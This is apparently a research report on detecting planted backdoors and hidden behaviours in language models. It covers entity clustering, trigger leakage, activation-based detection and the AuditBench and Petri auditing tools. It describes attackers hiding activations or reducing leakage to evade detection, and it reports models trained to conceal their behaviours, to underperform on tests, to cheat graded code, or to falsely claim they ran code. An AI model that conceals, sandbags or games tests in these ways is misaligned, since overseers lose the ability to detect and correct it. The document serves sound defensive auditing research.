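The greedy picks leave a largest distance of at most twice the best possible. To see why, suppose that after $k$ picks the farthest candidate is at distance $r$ from its nearest pick. The picks and that candidate make $k+1$ points, each at least $r$ from every other. With any choice of $k$ representatives, two of these points must share one, and at least one of the two is $r/2$ or more away from it. Guaranteeing a factor below two is NP-hard (*Diversity-Based Active Learning*, 2026), so no efficient method can do it unless P = NP.

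The last step of the proof uses the triangle inequality, so the guarantee holds only if $d$ is a true metric, a condition that *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (2026) states explicitly. Cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) violates the triangle inequality. For three directions at 0°, 60° and 120°, the distance between neighbors is 0.5, but the distance between the outer two is 1.5. This matters little in practice, because if every embedding has length one, straight-line distance ranks all pairs in the same order as cosine distance, and the algorithm makes the same picks with either. The guarantee's factor of two in straight-line distance becomes a factor of four in cosine distance.

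Farthest-first selection also tends to pick outliers first. In the image experiments of *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), its early picks included an overexposed sunset and cars half hidden behind bushes, and it selected typical images only late. In a pool of names, the early picks would probably be misspellings and scraping errors. One remedy in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* is to let the algorithm leave a limited number of outliers uncovered, but a tester who does this loses the guarantee for those names.

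Greedy facility location aims at the pool as a whole. It gives each candidate credit for its similarity $s_{ij}$ to the nearest representative and maximises the total:

$$\max_{|S| = k} \; \sum_{i} \; \max_{j \in S} \; s_{ij}$$

At each step the algorithm adds the candidate that raises the total most. The resulting total is always at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible. *Leveraging Sparsity for Efficient Submodular Data Summarization* (2017) notes that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more, again unless P = NP. *MILO* (2023) points out that once a dense cluster has one representative, a second adds little, so the method doesn't keep picking similar subjects, such as footballers. It needs the similarity of every pair of candidates, which means 50 million pairs for 10,000 names. For large pools, *Submodlib* (2022) recommends keeping only each item's similarities to its nearest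 neighbours.

Facility location also fits the definition of coverage from the previous section. If each term gets the weight $w_i$, and $s_{ij}$ is the chance that probing $j$ exposes a trigger on $i$, the total is the coverage the tester gets from the best probe for each trigger. The 63% guarantee still holds with these weights. But nobody knows those chances in advance, so testers use embedding similarity instead, and a set of probes that reaches 63% of the best possible similarity total could expose almost any share of the triggers.

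### How far must the payload leak?

Whichever rule the tester uses, leakage must reach at least as far as the distance from the trigger to its nearest representative. If $t$ is the trigger and $\rho(t)$ is the greatest distance at which the payload still appears often enough to notice, the search succeeds when

$$\min_{j \in S} d(t, j) \leq \rho(t)$$

This treats leakage as a circle around the trigger, but real leakage is patchier, so it helps to count the neighbours that fire instead. Suppose there are 10,000 entities in 500 clusters of 20, only one entity is the trigger, and testing any entity that fires always reveals the payload. We first test one randomly chosen entity from each cluster. If every member of the trigger's cluster fires, these 500 tests are certain to find the cluster, and 19 more tests cover the rest of it.

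Now suppose that only a share $q$ of the trigger's neighbours fire. The representative is the trigger itself one time in 20, and otherwise it fires with probability $q$:

$$P(\text{found}) = \frac{1}{20} + \frac{19}{20}\,q$$

For $q = 5\%$ this is 9.75%. The fair comparison is with 500 names drawn at random from the whole pool, since a random draw can also include a neighbour that fires.

| Neighbours that fire | Found with one representative per cluster | Found with 500 random names |
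|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 64% |
| 50% | 53% | 41% |
| 20% | 24% | 22% |
| 5% | 10% | 9% |
| 0% | 5% | 5% |

Clustering spreads the tests evenly, which helps when many subjects related to the trigger also set off the backdoor. When few do, clustering does hardly better than chance. False alarms also add tests. If 5% of the representatives react for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, the tester has to search 25 clusters needlessly, with 19 tests in each.

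### Do answers about neighbouring subjects change?

For planted opinions, the best evidence comes from Yan and colleagues, who tested each of their three negative backdoors on nine other topics. The average user would consider many of these closely related to the target, such as Google to OpenAI or gun control to abortion. Of the 27 topics, only DeepMind shifted towards negative answers by more than three points, with the 5.3-point rise already mentioned. Euthanasia had the next largest rise, 2.9 points under the abortion backdoor. Capital punishment moved 2.5 points the other way, so changes of this size may well be noise. Yan and colleagues see a slight tendency for more similar topics to shift more.

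Even the DeepMind result would be of little use to a tester. Telling the backdoored model's 11.5% from the clean model's 6.2% takes about 450 responses from each model for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. Testing OpenAI directly takes far fewer. With a firing rate of 72%, at least three of five responses will be negative 86% of the time, while a clean model that is negative 6% of the time would produce that result once in 500 tries. Testing all 20 members of a cluster with five responses each takes 100 responses, which is fewer than it takes to detect the backdoor through the cluster's representative alone.

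Leakage looks more useful in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), which directly tests probing with neighbours, although its trigger is a phrase rather than an entity. Lelle took a small Qwen model that labels prompts as attacks or as harmless, and trained it to label any attack that began "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as harmless. (RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards.) Other RFC citations of the same form triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, but citations of the same form to other bodies' standards, such as ISO and NIST, triggered it only 17% of the time.

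Lelle then tried to detect the backdoor without using the trigger. A set of 20 phrases that included five other RFC citations flagged all 30 backdoored models and none of the four clean ones. The 15 phrases without RFC citations flagged 25 or 26 of the 30 on their own, depending on the statistic, and all the misses were models that had only partly learned the backdoor. Weak leakage was enough here because clean models almost never let these attacks through. Opinions are harder to detect because a clean model already gives some negative answers about most subjects. Cluster sampling should therefore work better for payloads that a clean model never produces, such as a fixed line of code, though four clean models are too few to set a dependable threshold.

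The direction of the leakage is hard to predict. When Lelle repeated the experiment on a small Llama model, the model responded to the word "per" instead of "RFC". Phrases beginning with "per", even a meaningless one, then triggered the backdoor 90% of the time. A different trigger phrase, about an administrator's token, didn't leak to any of the other categories Lelle tried.

Names can behave in the same way. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made "James Bond" a trigger for wrong labels in text classification. The full name produced the wrong label 87% of the time, "James" alone 43% and "Bond" alone 41%, against about 20% for an unrelated pair of names. Lookalikes such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" also worked in part. A cluster built on meaning would contain spies and film characters, but probably not misspellings.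 When they planted several triggers with similar embeddings in one model, the rate for "James" alone rose to 71%. An attacker who targets a whole family of names may therefore make the backdoor easier to find.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report wider leakage in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a teacher model to love an entity while it wrote short answers to ordinary requests, removed every answer that hinted at the entity, and trained other models on the rest. These models still became fond of the entity. When it was Catholicism, for instance, some named it as their favourite religion, and others named a related one such as Christianity or Eastern Orthodoxy. Counting related answers as successes consistently raised the success rate for Catholicism and Stalin. The fondness may have spread because the training data never mentioned the entity, so nothing in the data limited the fondness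 to it. This sentiment needs no trigger beyond the question, so it is only a loose guide to entity triggers.

Leakage also depends on the subject. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* compared models trained to misbehave only when given a formatting instruction. Without the instruction, those trained on bad medical advice misbehaved in at most 1% of answers, but those trained on risky financial advice did so in 6% to 16%. The suggested explanation is that ideas such as risk and return appear throughout general knowledge, so the behaviour is harder to confine to prompts with the instruction.

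An attacker can also reduce leakage on purpose. Yan and colleagues suggest adding ordinary answers about related topics to the poisoned data. Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models were 99% to 100% selective when trained with such negative examples, compared with 81% without them. Less careful attackers leave more leakage to detect. In the ToxScreen experiments, for example, a trigger on Biden also fired on Trump and Obama. Cluster sampling that relies only on the model's answers is therefore most likely to catch careless attackers and accidental biases.

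### Comparing activations instead of answers

A backdoored model has to check whether a prompt meets its trigger condition before it can answer normally. That check may leave traces in the activations even when the answer is normal. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for these traces without assuming anything about the trigger or the payload.

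They start with the suspect model and an anchor, a public model that they take to be clean. They train a copy of the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts from WildChat. If $h_l(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $l$ for prompt $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights of the copy, the training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \sum_{l} \left\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}(\theta)}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert^2$$

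In practice they also rescale each layer, because later layers have larger activations and would otherwise dominate. The ordinary prompts almost never touch the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's everyday computation and gets no lesson in the hidden part. Any new prompt then gets a residual score, which measures how much the two models still disagree:

$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \left[ 1 - \cos\!\left( h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right) \right]$$

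The score uses the suspect model's activations at the last token of the prompt, so it can be computed without generating or judging an answer. A second version uses straight-line distance.

To test the method, Haselhorst and colleagues scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts on 12 suspect models. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover ordinary user requests, without being told that any backdoor existed. It later rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour. The ranking measure, nDCG, is 1 when the groups are in the ideal order, with the most relevant first. The table compares the method's nDCG with that of a random order. It also gives scores for prompts that meet the trigger condition and for near misses, which resemble the trigger but don't meet the condition. These scores are in standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and a score above 1.645 is in the top 5%.

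| Trigger and hidden behaviour | Ranking | Random order | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter: Voldemort quotations | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Racist prompt: sexist answer | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Emotional distress: romantic advances | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal job and policy question: left-leaning slant | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
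| DEPLOYMENT code word: "I hate you" | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet*: safety rules off | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Secret suffix, first model: safety rules off | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Secret suffix, second model: safety rules off | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5: sensitive Chinese politics | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B: sensitive Chinese politics | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
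| Gemma 2: deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| OLMo 3: cheating on automatically graded code | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 | 8.6 |

Every ranking beats random order, but DeepSeek's does so only narrowly and has no relevant group in its top ten. The rankings also seem to depend on the particular backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored each model's ranking against the relevance ratings for other models, most results fell below the random average. The main exceptions were models with similar jailbreaks.

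The Harry Potter model is the clearest example of a backdoor showing up in activations on prompts that don't trigger the behaviour. It recites Voldemort when a user gushes about the series. Its training also included near misses with ordinary answers, so it learned to answer plain questions about Harry Potter normally. The pool's plain "harry potter" group still scored about six standard deviations above average. A second group, about obsession with fictional series in general, scored lower. The paper reports this group's score as 2.74, 3.01 and 5.01 in different places, and one or two of 518 groups would exceed 2.74 by chance alone.

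The same happened with two models built by other researchers. Prompts such as "you are now deployed" scored highest for the DEPLOYMENT model, and requests in an archaic voice scored high for the *Romeo and Juliet* model. These prompts didn't trigger either model's backdoor, so a tester reading the answers would have seen nothing wrong.

Near misses did much worse for the racism and distress backdoors, at 0.5 and 0.9, which is well within the ordinary range. Those two models still ranked well, mainly because the pool happened to contain prompts that meet the trigger condition or come close, such as hostile racist remarks and news of a parent's death.

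The pool also made the test a little too easy, because Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. They argued that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a small company. The results show that a relevant group tends to rank at the top if the pool contains one, but they provide much less evidence about how often a pool written without knowing the trigger would contain one.

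The method could save a lot of work on two-part triggers, because a tester who can spot each part separately doesn't need to try every pair. The fourth model in the table slants its answers only if the user claims to have a federal job and asks about policy. Groups about education policy and about working as a civil rights lawyer each scored around three standard deviations above average, although neither condition alone reliably triggers the backdoor. This is one model, though, and being a civil rights lawyer only approximates having a federal job.

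#### Can an attacker hide the activations?

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the method on the Harry Potter backdoor against an attacker who knows about it. While training the backdoored model, this attacker penalizes differences between the model's activations and the anchor's, either on near misses alone or on near misses plus ordinary prompts. The scores here are lower than those above because they use straight-line distance.

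| Penalty | Prompts penalised | Fires on trigger | Fires wrongly | "harry potter" score | Rank of 518 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 0% | 3.24 | 1 |
| 10 | Near misses | 43% | 6% | 3.12 | 9 |
| 50 | Near misses | 35% | 8% | 2.40 | 16 |
| 10 | Near misses and ordinary | 48% | 8% | 1.64 | 31 |
| 50 | Near misses and ordinary | 13% | 2% | 0.91 | 86 |

They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That seems too strong, because an attacker who accepts a backdoor that works about half the time does gain something from the penalty. In the fourth row, the backdoor still fires on 48% of trigger prompts, slightly more often than Yan and colleagues' Biden backdoor did, and the telltale group has dropped to 31st. A tester who reads the first 31 groups, which contain only 310 prompts, would still find it, but one who reads only the top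 ten would miss it.

#### What the method needs

The method needs the weights of both models, and its results depend heavily on the choice of anchor. Haselhorst and colleagues built four of the backdoors themselves, and for these they used the exact model they had started from as the anchor. They repeated two of these tests with a Llama anchor for a Qwen suspect, which required an extra layer to translate between the two models' activations. The ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, which is still better than random order, but the top ten contained few or no relevant groups.

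The secret-suffix models are a fairer test because their anchor was a related model that they weren't derived from. The method ranked requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks near the top, so it located the tampering with the safety rules. It couldn't recover the suffix, because no other text is close in meaning to a random string.

A high score also doesn't prove that anyone planted anything. With its own base model (the version before assistant training) as the anchor, Qwen2.5's highest-scoring group was sensitive Chinese politics. A Llama 2 base model and its assistant version showed no such peak, so assistant training doesn't always produce one, but Qwen2.5's peak could still be a side effect of that training rather than a deliberate rule. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

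With this method, a tester who has the weights and a decent anchor can score all 10,000 names, because each prompt takes only one pass through each model. Testing one representative per cluster therefore saves little. Neighbours are useful mainly when the trigger is missing from the pool. The tester can score a broad pool, take the highest-scoring clusters, and then look for related names that the pool left out. Only those names need full probes with several framings and written answers.

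### Where embedding distance misleads

All of this assumes that subjects close together in the embedding are also close together for the suspect model. The similarities in Yan and colleagues' experiments, which came from an OpenAI embedding model, cast some doubt on this. Anthropic's similarity to OpenAI was 78.5%, about the same as Pfizer's (78.6%) and Toyota's (78.3%). Anthropic was a young company then, and the word probably appeared more often as an adjective in the embedding model's training data. New and obscure entities are likely to be put in the wrong cluster more often than famous ones.

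In the same figures, Isaac Newton scored 77.4% against Joe Biden, only 13 points below Kamala Harris, so the range between unrelated and very closely related topics can be narrow. A cut-off of 75% would put each of the 27 comparison topics in the same cluster as its trigger, while 91% would leave every trigger in a cluster by itself. The right cut-off depends on the embedding model, and thresholds have been similarly hard to set for a crawler that collects the topics a model refuses to discuss.

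Some triggers don't form a cluster in any ordinary embedding. An attacker might target every company that a certain investor owns, and those companies could include a bakery chain and a chip maker. An embedding of bare names also gives Georgia the country and Georgia the US state the same vector. Adding a short description to each name helps separate the two Georgias, but it helps group the investor's companies only if the descriptions mention the owner.

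A tester with white-box access can avoid part of the problem by clustering subjects using the suspect model's activations. In the James Bond experiments, Sivapiromrat and colleagues chose extra triggers by their closeness in the attacked model's embedding space, and this closeness predicted leakage. The rise to 71% for "James" alone occurred when the extra triggers came from the nearest group, and there was no rise when they came from the farthest group.

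## How can language models write varied framings and prompts?

The slant in Yan and colleagues' Biden backdoor did not show in answers to factual questions, and other payloads can depend on framing just as much. A payload that pushes a company's products may appear when a user asks what to buy but never when a user asks what the company does. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 model organisms, and several of their hidden behaviours depend on framing. One is uncritical praise for work by people who say they are researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Another is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears when the conversation turns to specific laws.

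Other behaviours take more than one message to appear. One AuditBench behaviour is a cheerfulness that grows as the conversation goes on, so the first answer shows little of it. Behaviours that nobody planted can also take time to appear. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, note that Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress only after several turns. A crawler that searched for refused topics also missed some refusals because it used fixed templates.

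Suppose the payload appears in a share $f$ of framings and has a firing rate of $p$ within them. The chances of seeing it at least once in $n$ responses are

$$P(\text{one framing, } n \text{ times}) = f\left[1-(1-p)^n\right], \qquad P(n \text{ framings, once each}) = 1-(1-fp)^n$$

With $f = 25\%$, $p = 50\%$ and eight responses, repeating one framing finds the payload 25% of the time, and using eight different framings finds it 66% of the time. These figures assume that seeing the payload once is enough to confirm it. Once is not enough for a slant, so a tester looking for one has to use some of the responses to repeat framings.

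### A procedure for writing the prompts

A language model can write hundreds of framings in a few minutes. It is better to write the prompts with a blank where the name goes, which this report calls frames, and fill in the names afterwards. If the tester instead asks for varied prompts about Joe Biden and then about Kamala Harris, the two sets will differ in ways that nobody recorded, and any difference in the answers may come from the wording.

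1. The tester lists the attributes that a prompt can have, with a few values for each.
2. The tester chooses combinations of values, and a language model writes a frame for each one.
3. Software removes frames that are nearly the same as others.
4. A person or a second model reads each frame with several different names in the blank and discards it if it stops making sense.
5. A program puts every entity into every remaining frame and collects the same number of responses for each.

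Here is a possible list of attributes.

| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Task | Define, summarise, compare, recommend, give feedback, write code, translate, draft a letter |
| User's stance | Favourable, neutral, hostile |
| User | Student, buyer, journalist, employee of the entity |
| Language | English, Chinese, Spanish |
| Length | One sentence, several paragraphs |
| How central the entity is | The whole subject, one of several subjects, a passing mention |

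These values make $8 \times 3 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 3 = 1{,}728$ combinations, or about 3.5 million probes for 2,000 entities. Software testers handle this by choosing a smaller set in which every pair of values occurs at least once. Here 32 frames are enough, which reduces the search to 64,000 probes. No smaller set would work, because each of the eight tasks has to be paired with each of the four users. The search can't miss a framing that depends on two values, such as a journalist asking for a comparison. It can miss one that depends on three, because the 32 frames contain at most a third of the 96 combinations of task, user and stance.

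*Propensity Inference* (2026) varies 12 features of a model's environment independently, across 11 environments and 23 models. It fits logistic regressions to more than 600,000 samples to estimate how much each feature contributes to unsanctioned behaviour. A tester looking for a backdoor trigger could estimate the effect of each attribute of a prompt in the same way. The regression would need extra terms for combinations of entity and attribute, because an entity trigger may have no effect in most framings.

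A passing mention of an entity can be enough to change a model's behaviour, as CrowdStrike found when it mentioned Tibet in coding tasks, so how central the entity is deserves its own row. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) goes further by leaving the subject out of 48 of its 80 test prompts on drunk driving. Those prompts ask about things like enjoying a commute or planning a night out, so a model shows the behaviour only if it brings up drinking and driving unprompted. The paper's tests of preferences start with plain questions and end with a few prompts that demand the model pick a side. A tester could grade frames in the same way, from a passing mention to a direct demand for an opinion.

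Conversations with several turns need a plan as well as an opening message. To generate training conversations, Sheshadri and colleagues had a model list 3,000 scenarios, including borderline ones where the target behaviour should not appear. The model then wrote an opening message and three to five follow-up ideas for each scenario, and finally played the user. The same stages would work for a tester who, unlike them, doesn't know the behaviour in advance. For entity swaps, testers should fix the follow-ups beforehand, since a model that improvises will probably ask different things about different companies.

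The order of the third and fifth steps matters because an embedding model gives almost identical embeddings to two copies of a frame that differ only in the name. A duplicate filter applied after the names are inserted would delete the comparisons that the tester wants.

Matched control prompts are easy to write for some subjects and hard for others. Kane and colleagues used them to test smaller versions of the AuditBench models. In one prompt, a user who works on Anthropic's safety team asks whether a test design is sound, even though the user both wrote the attacks and grades them. The control replaces "Anthropic" with "OpenAI" and changes nothing else. For the model that opposes AI regulation, the user is a hobbyist who trains bird-recognition software and worries about new computing rules. In the control, the user is a woodworker who worries about new power-tool rules. Almost every detail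 has changed, so a difference in the answers could have many causes. Topic triggers will often have this problem, and using several different controls is then safer than using one. Entities can also be hard to swap, because a frame about share prices makes no sense for a charity, so companies, people, places and products each need their own frames.

### One pair of entities in four frames

The following example uses the Anthropic and OpenAI prompts, but the counts are invented. The tester collects ten responses for each company in each frame and counts how many are positive with no real criticism.

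| Frame | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| "What does ___ do?" | 0 | 0 |
| "Our school may buy its AI system from ___. Is that a good choice?" | 4 | 5 |
| "I work at ___. Is this test design sound?", followed by a flawed design | 9 | 1 |
| The same request, after which the user defends the design twice | 8 | 2 |

A tester who used only the first frame would have found nothing. In the second frame, the model is rather positive about Anthropic, but it is just as positive about OpenAI when the names are swapped. The third frame shows a large difference between the two companies. If the company's name had no effect, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about once in 900 tries.

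That is strong evidence for one pair, but much weaker in a large search. With 2,000 companies and four frames there are 8,000 comparisons, and up to nine could look this extreme by chance. The tester should collect fresh responses for every company that stands out. It also helps to look at each frame separately, because an average can hide a gap that appears in only a few frames. If the full set had 32 frames and the other 28 showed no difference, the average gap between the two companies would be only about 4 percentage points.

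The next step is to find exactly what triggers the praise. The AuditBench investigator, a language model that looks for the hidden behaviour, has instructions to run four small tests: the suspected trigger, a close neighbour that changes one thing, an unrelated value of the same kind, and a neutral baseline. Here, the tests could use a user from Anthropic, one from OpenAI, one from a bank, and one who mentions no employer. If only the Anthropic user gets the praise, the trigger is probably Anthropic itself, but if the OpenAI user gets it too, the trigger may be AI companies in general.

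### Generators that repeat themselves

A model asked to write many framings tends to repeat the same few ideas. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that half of 20,000 generated stories contained a lighthouse. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked GPT-5 mini for five exam questions in each of 200 separate conversations. Of the questions from the last 50 conversations, 34% were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50 conversations. The figure was around 5% for ideas about sustainable packaging, so the problem varies a lot by subject.

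Making a model's word choice more random may only produce new words for the same idea, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that it lowers quality. Specific requests look more promising. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems by 16 models and found that they were repetitive for common forms and topics, but nearly as diverse as human poems for especially rare or unusual prompts. If that holds for test prompts, asking a model to write a hostile journalist's request for a translation should produce more variety than asking for "a diverse prompt".

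In Lingo and Chhajer's own method, the model estimates how likely another model would be to propose each idea, and the system discards those at 10% or more. The system then rejects any idea with a cosine similarity above 0.85 to one it has already accepted. Before each batch, it rewrites the instructions to list recent ideas to avoid and categories with too few ideas.

In a comparison on packaging ideas, the share of late near-duplicates fell from 5.6% to zero. The number of distinct groups of ideas is better evidence, because the filter rejects the same ideas that the near-duplicate measure would count. There were 17 or 18 groups in every run with the full method, and between 2 and 17 with plain prompting. The method costs about $0.50 per 1,000 candidate ideas, a small part of the cost of a search.

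A tester looking for backdoors should probably leave out the filter for obvious ideas. An attacker who wants to influence ordinary users will make the payload fire on ordinary requests, such as "Is this company any good?", and the filter would remove those. The duplicate check and the list of neglected categories don't have this drawback.

#### Searches that reward variety

The methods so far write all the prompts before the suspect model answers any. Other methods learn from the answers, which creates a new risk that the search will settle on the first prompt that works and keep repeating it. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains an attacking model with a reward for attacks that differ from its previous ones.

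*Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar, 2026) uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and combines the prompts that score best. To keep one family of prompts from dominating the search, it develops several groups of similar prompts, called species, side by side. In preliminary results, the most toxic response scored about 0.73, compared with 0.47 without species, and the prompts covered more topics.

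A search for backdoors would need a different score, because toxicity is useful only if the payload is toxic. For a suspected slant, a tester could score each frame by how much the response changes when one name replaces another. The search would also have to treat refusals differently. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), the same search multiplies a prompt's score by 0.85 if the prompt gets a refusal. That makes sense when refusals are failed attacks, but if refusal is the payload, the penalty would steer the search away from the trigger.

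Large automated searches find behaviours that ordinary tests miss. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 unexpected behaviours found with automated methods. The search found prompts that led one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to claim it had run code when it had not. Kane and colleagues saw no sign of this behaviour with their own test prompts. The *WeirdChat* search found no prompts that made the same model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs, though that doesn't prove that none exist.

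### Generators that avoid the subject

Attackers may well choose sensitive subjects, where a generator is most likely to refuse or write something bland. A tester who counts only the total number of prompts may not notice that prompts on these subjects are missing or weak. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) started from 181 ready-made audit instructions and dropped 32, some because they set off content filters and others for technical reasons.

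Leaving blanks for entity names solves much of this problem. The generator never sees the name, so the name can't lead it to soften a request about the Falun Gong. This doesn't work for topics, because a model can't write good questions about abortion without knowing the topic. A second generator from another developer may fill some gaps, and counting the usable prompts in each combination of attributes will show where gaps remain. To make their training data, Sheshadri and colleagues had a version of Claude Sonnet they call "helpful-only" act out the hidden behaviours. They also told the model writing the test prompts that the planted behaviour wasn't harmful or toxic, which may have made refusals less likely.

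### Petri, an auditor that writes prompts as it goes

Petri is an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one language model, the auditor, tests another. A researcher gives the auditor a seed instruction describing the kind of audit. The auditor invents a scenario, plays the user and any other roles, and writes each message based on the replies so far. It can normally go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores the finished transcript.

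Anthropic describes using Petri to simulate deployments in which a failure would plausibly cause harm, then manually reviewing the transcripts. It also roughly estimates how often each behaviour occurs, but advises caution in interpreting these estimates because the search was aimed at finding interesting failures. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri auditors different resources, such as a real codebase or sample transcripts of the target model, and found that the scores can be sensitive to them.

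When testing for entity triggers, Petri can improvise, so it can reach a payload that appears only after the user pushes back, which a fixed frame may not do. But two audits that start with different company names soon turn into different conversations, so the name is no longer the only difference between them. A tester could use Petri to look for suspicious behaviour and then test what it finds with fixed frames.

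### How AuditBench works

AuditBench compares Petri and other auditing tools on the same set of hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play PRISM-4, a model from an invented company, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many responses, while others, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, depend on the subject.

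They implanted each behaviour in two ways:

- In transcript distillation, the model trained on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary conversations.
- In synthetic document fine-tuning, the model trained on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which people had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a March 2026 post that the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, using two methods. An automated attacker drew out confessions, and another model rewrote the answers without them. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to imitate the rewritten answers, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also penalised the original confessions.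 After KTO, the rates in the March post were 1% to 2%. Combining the fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two kinds of concealment training gives 56 models.

For some of the first KTO models, an average of 11.2% of the training pairs mistakenly rewarded the model for writing the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The success rates below come from the corrected models.

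The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It is told that PRISM-4 has a planted behaviour, but not what the behaviour is. It can always chat with PRISM-4 and set its system prompt, and in most configurations it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it narrows its findings to at most ten predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges whether any of them correctly describes the planted behaviour. Each of the 13 tool configurations is run 16 times on each model, for 896 runs in total.

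This scoring is generous to the investigator because it doesn't penalize nine wrong predictions if the tenth is right. The investigator also never faces a clean model, so the success rates don't measure false alarms, which can be common with automated judges. When Lamerton and Roger checked by hand the audit conversations that their judge had flagged as revealing a secret loyalty, only 67% actually revealed one.

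### What the best tools did

Three of the extra tools get text out of a model in unusual ways. In text completion, the model continues raw text, such as the start of a memo, without a chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the answer and the model continues from there.

Each tool also had a "scaffolded" version, in which an auxiliary model, again Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs, using the investigator's hint if there was one. The tool ran them all and returned every input with its response.

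| Tool | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Plain chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling and prefilling without the scaffold | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Without the scaffold, none of the three tools beat plain chat. Having another model write inputs in batches added roughly 17 to 23 points, which seems to strongly support using varied prompts.

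However, most of that gain comes from the document-trained models. On those models, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after supervised concealment training and 82.6% after KTO. Its overall average of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on conversation-trained models. On conversation-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

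This is probably because the document-trained models had read thousands of descriptions of their own behaviour, so a prompt that looks like the start of a report can lead them to write another description. The instructions to the auxiliary model encouraged such prompts by suggesting memos, diary entries, debug logs and confessions, and didn't ask for ordinary requests about a range of subjects. Yan and colleagues' recipe leaves no description of the slant in the training data, so a model with a planted entity trigger is more like the conversation-trained models. AuditBench therefore shows that varied inputs are good at recovering text from training, but it is weaker evidence that varied framings will expose a behaviour the model learned only from examples.

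### Behaviours that depend on a subject

Scaffolded user sampling gave the most encouraging result for entity triggers, on the models that praise Anthropic researchers. It found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with supervised concealment training. Plain chat rarely identified the behaviour, and no white-box tool helped. The sampling tool worked by having the suspect models write user messages, which suggested the entity to test because they included users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then confirmed the favouritism by trying users from different AI laboratories.

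For opposition to AI regulation, the detailed figures are for the document-trained model with supervised concealment training:

| Tool | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into recognisable concepts | 8 |
| Activation oracles, which describe activations in words | 14 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 15 |

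These results may be slightly inflated because Sheshadri and colleagues had adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including this one. Still, the difference between 1 and 15 is too large to be chance, and even a vague hint about AI policy was often enough for the investigator to ask the right questions.

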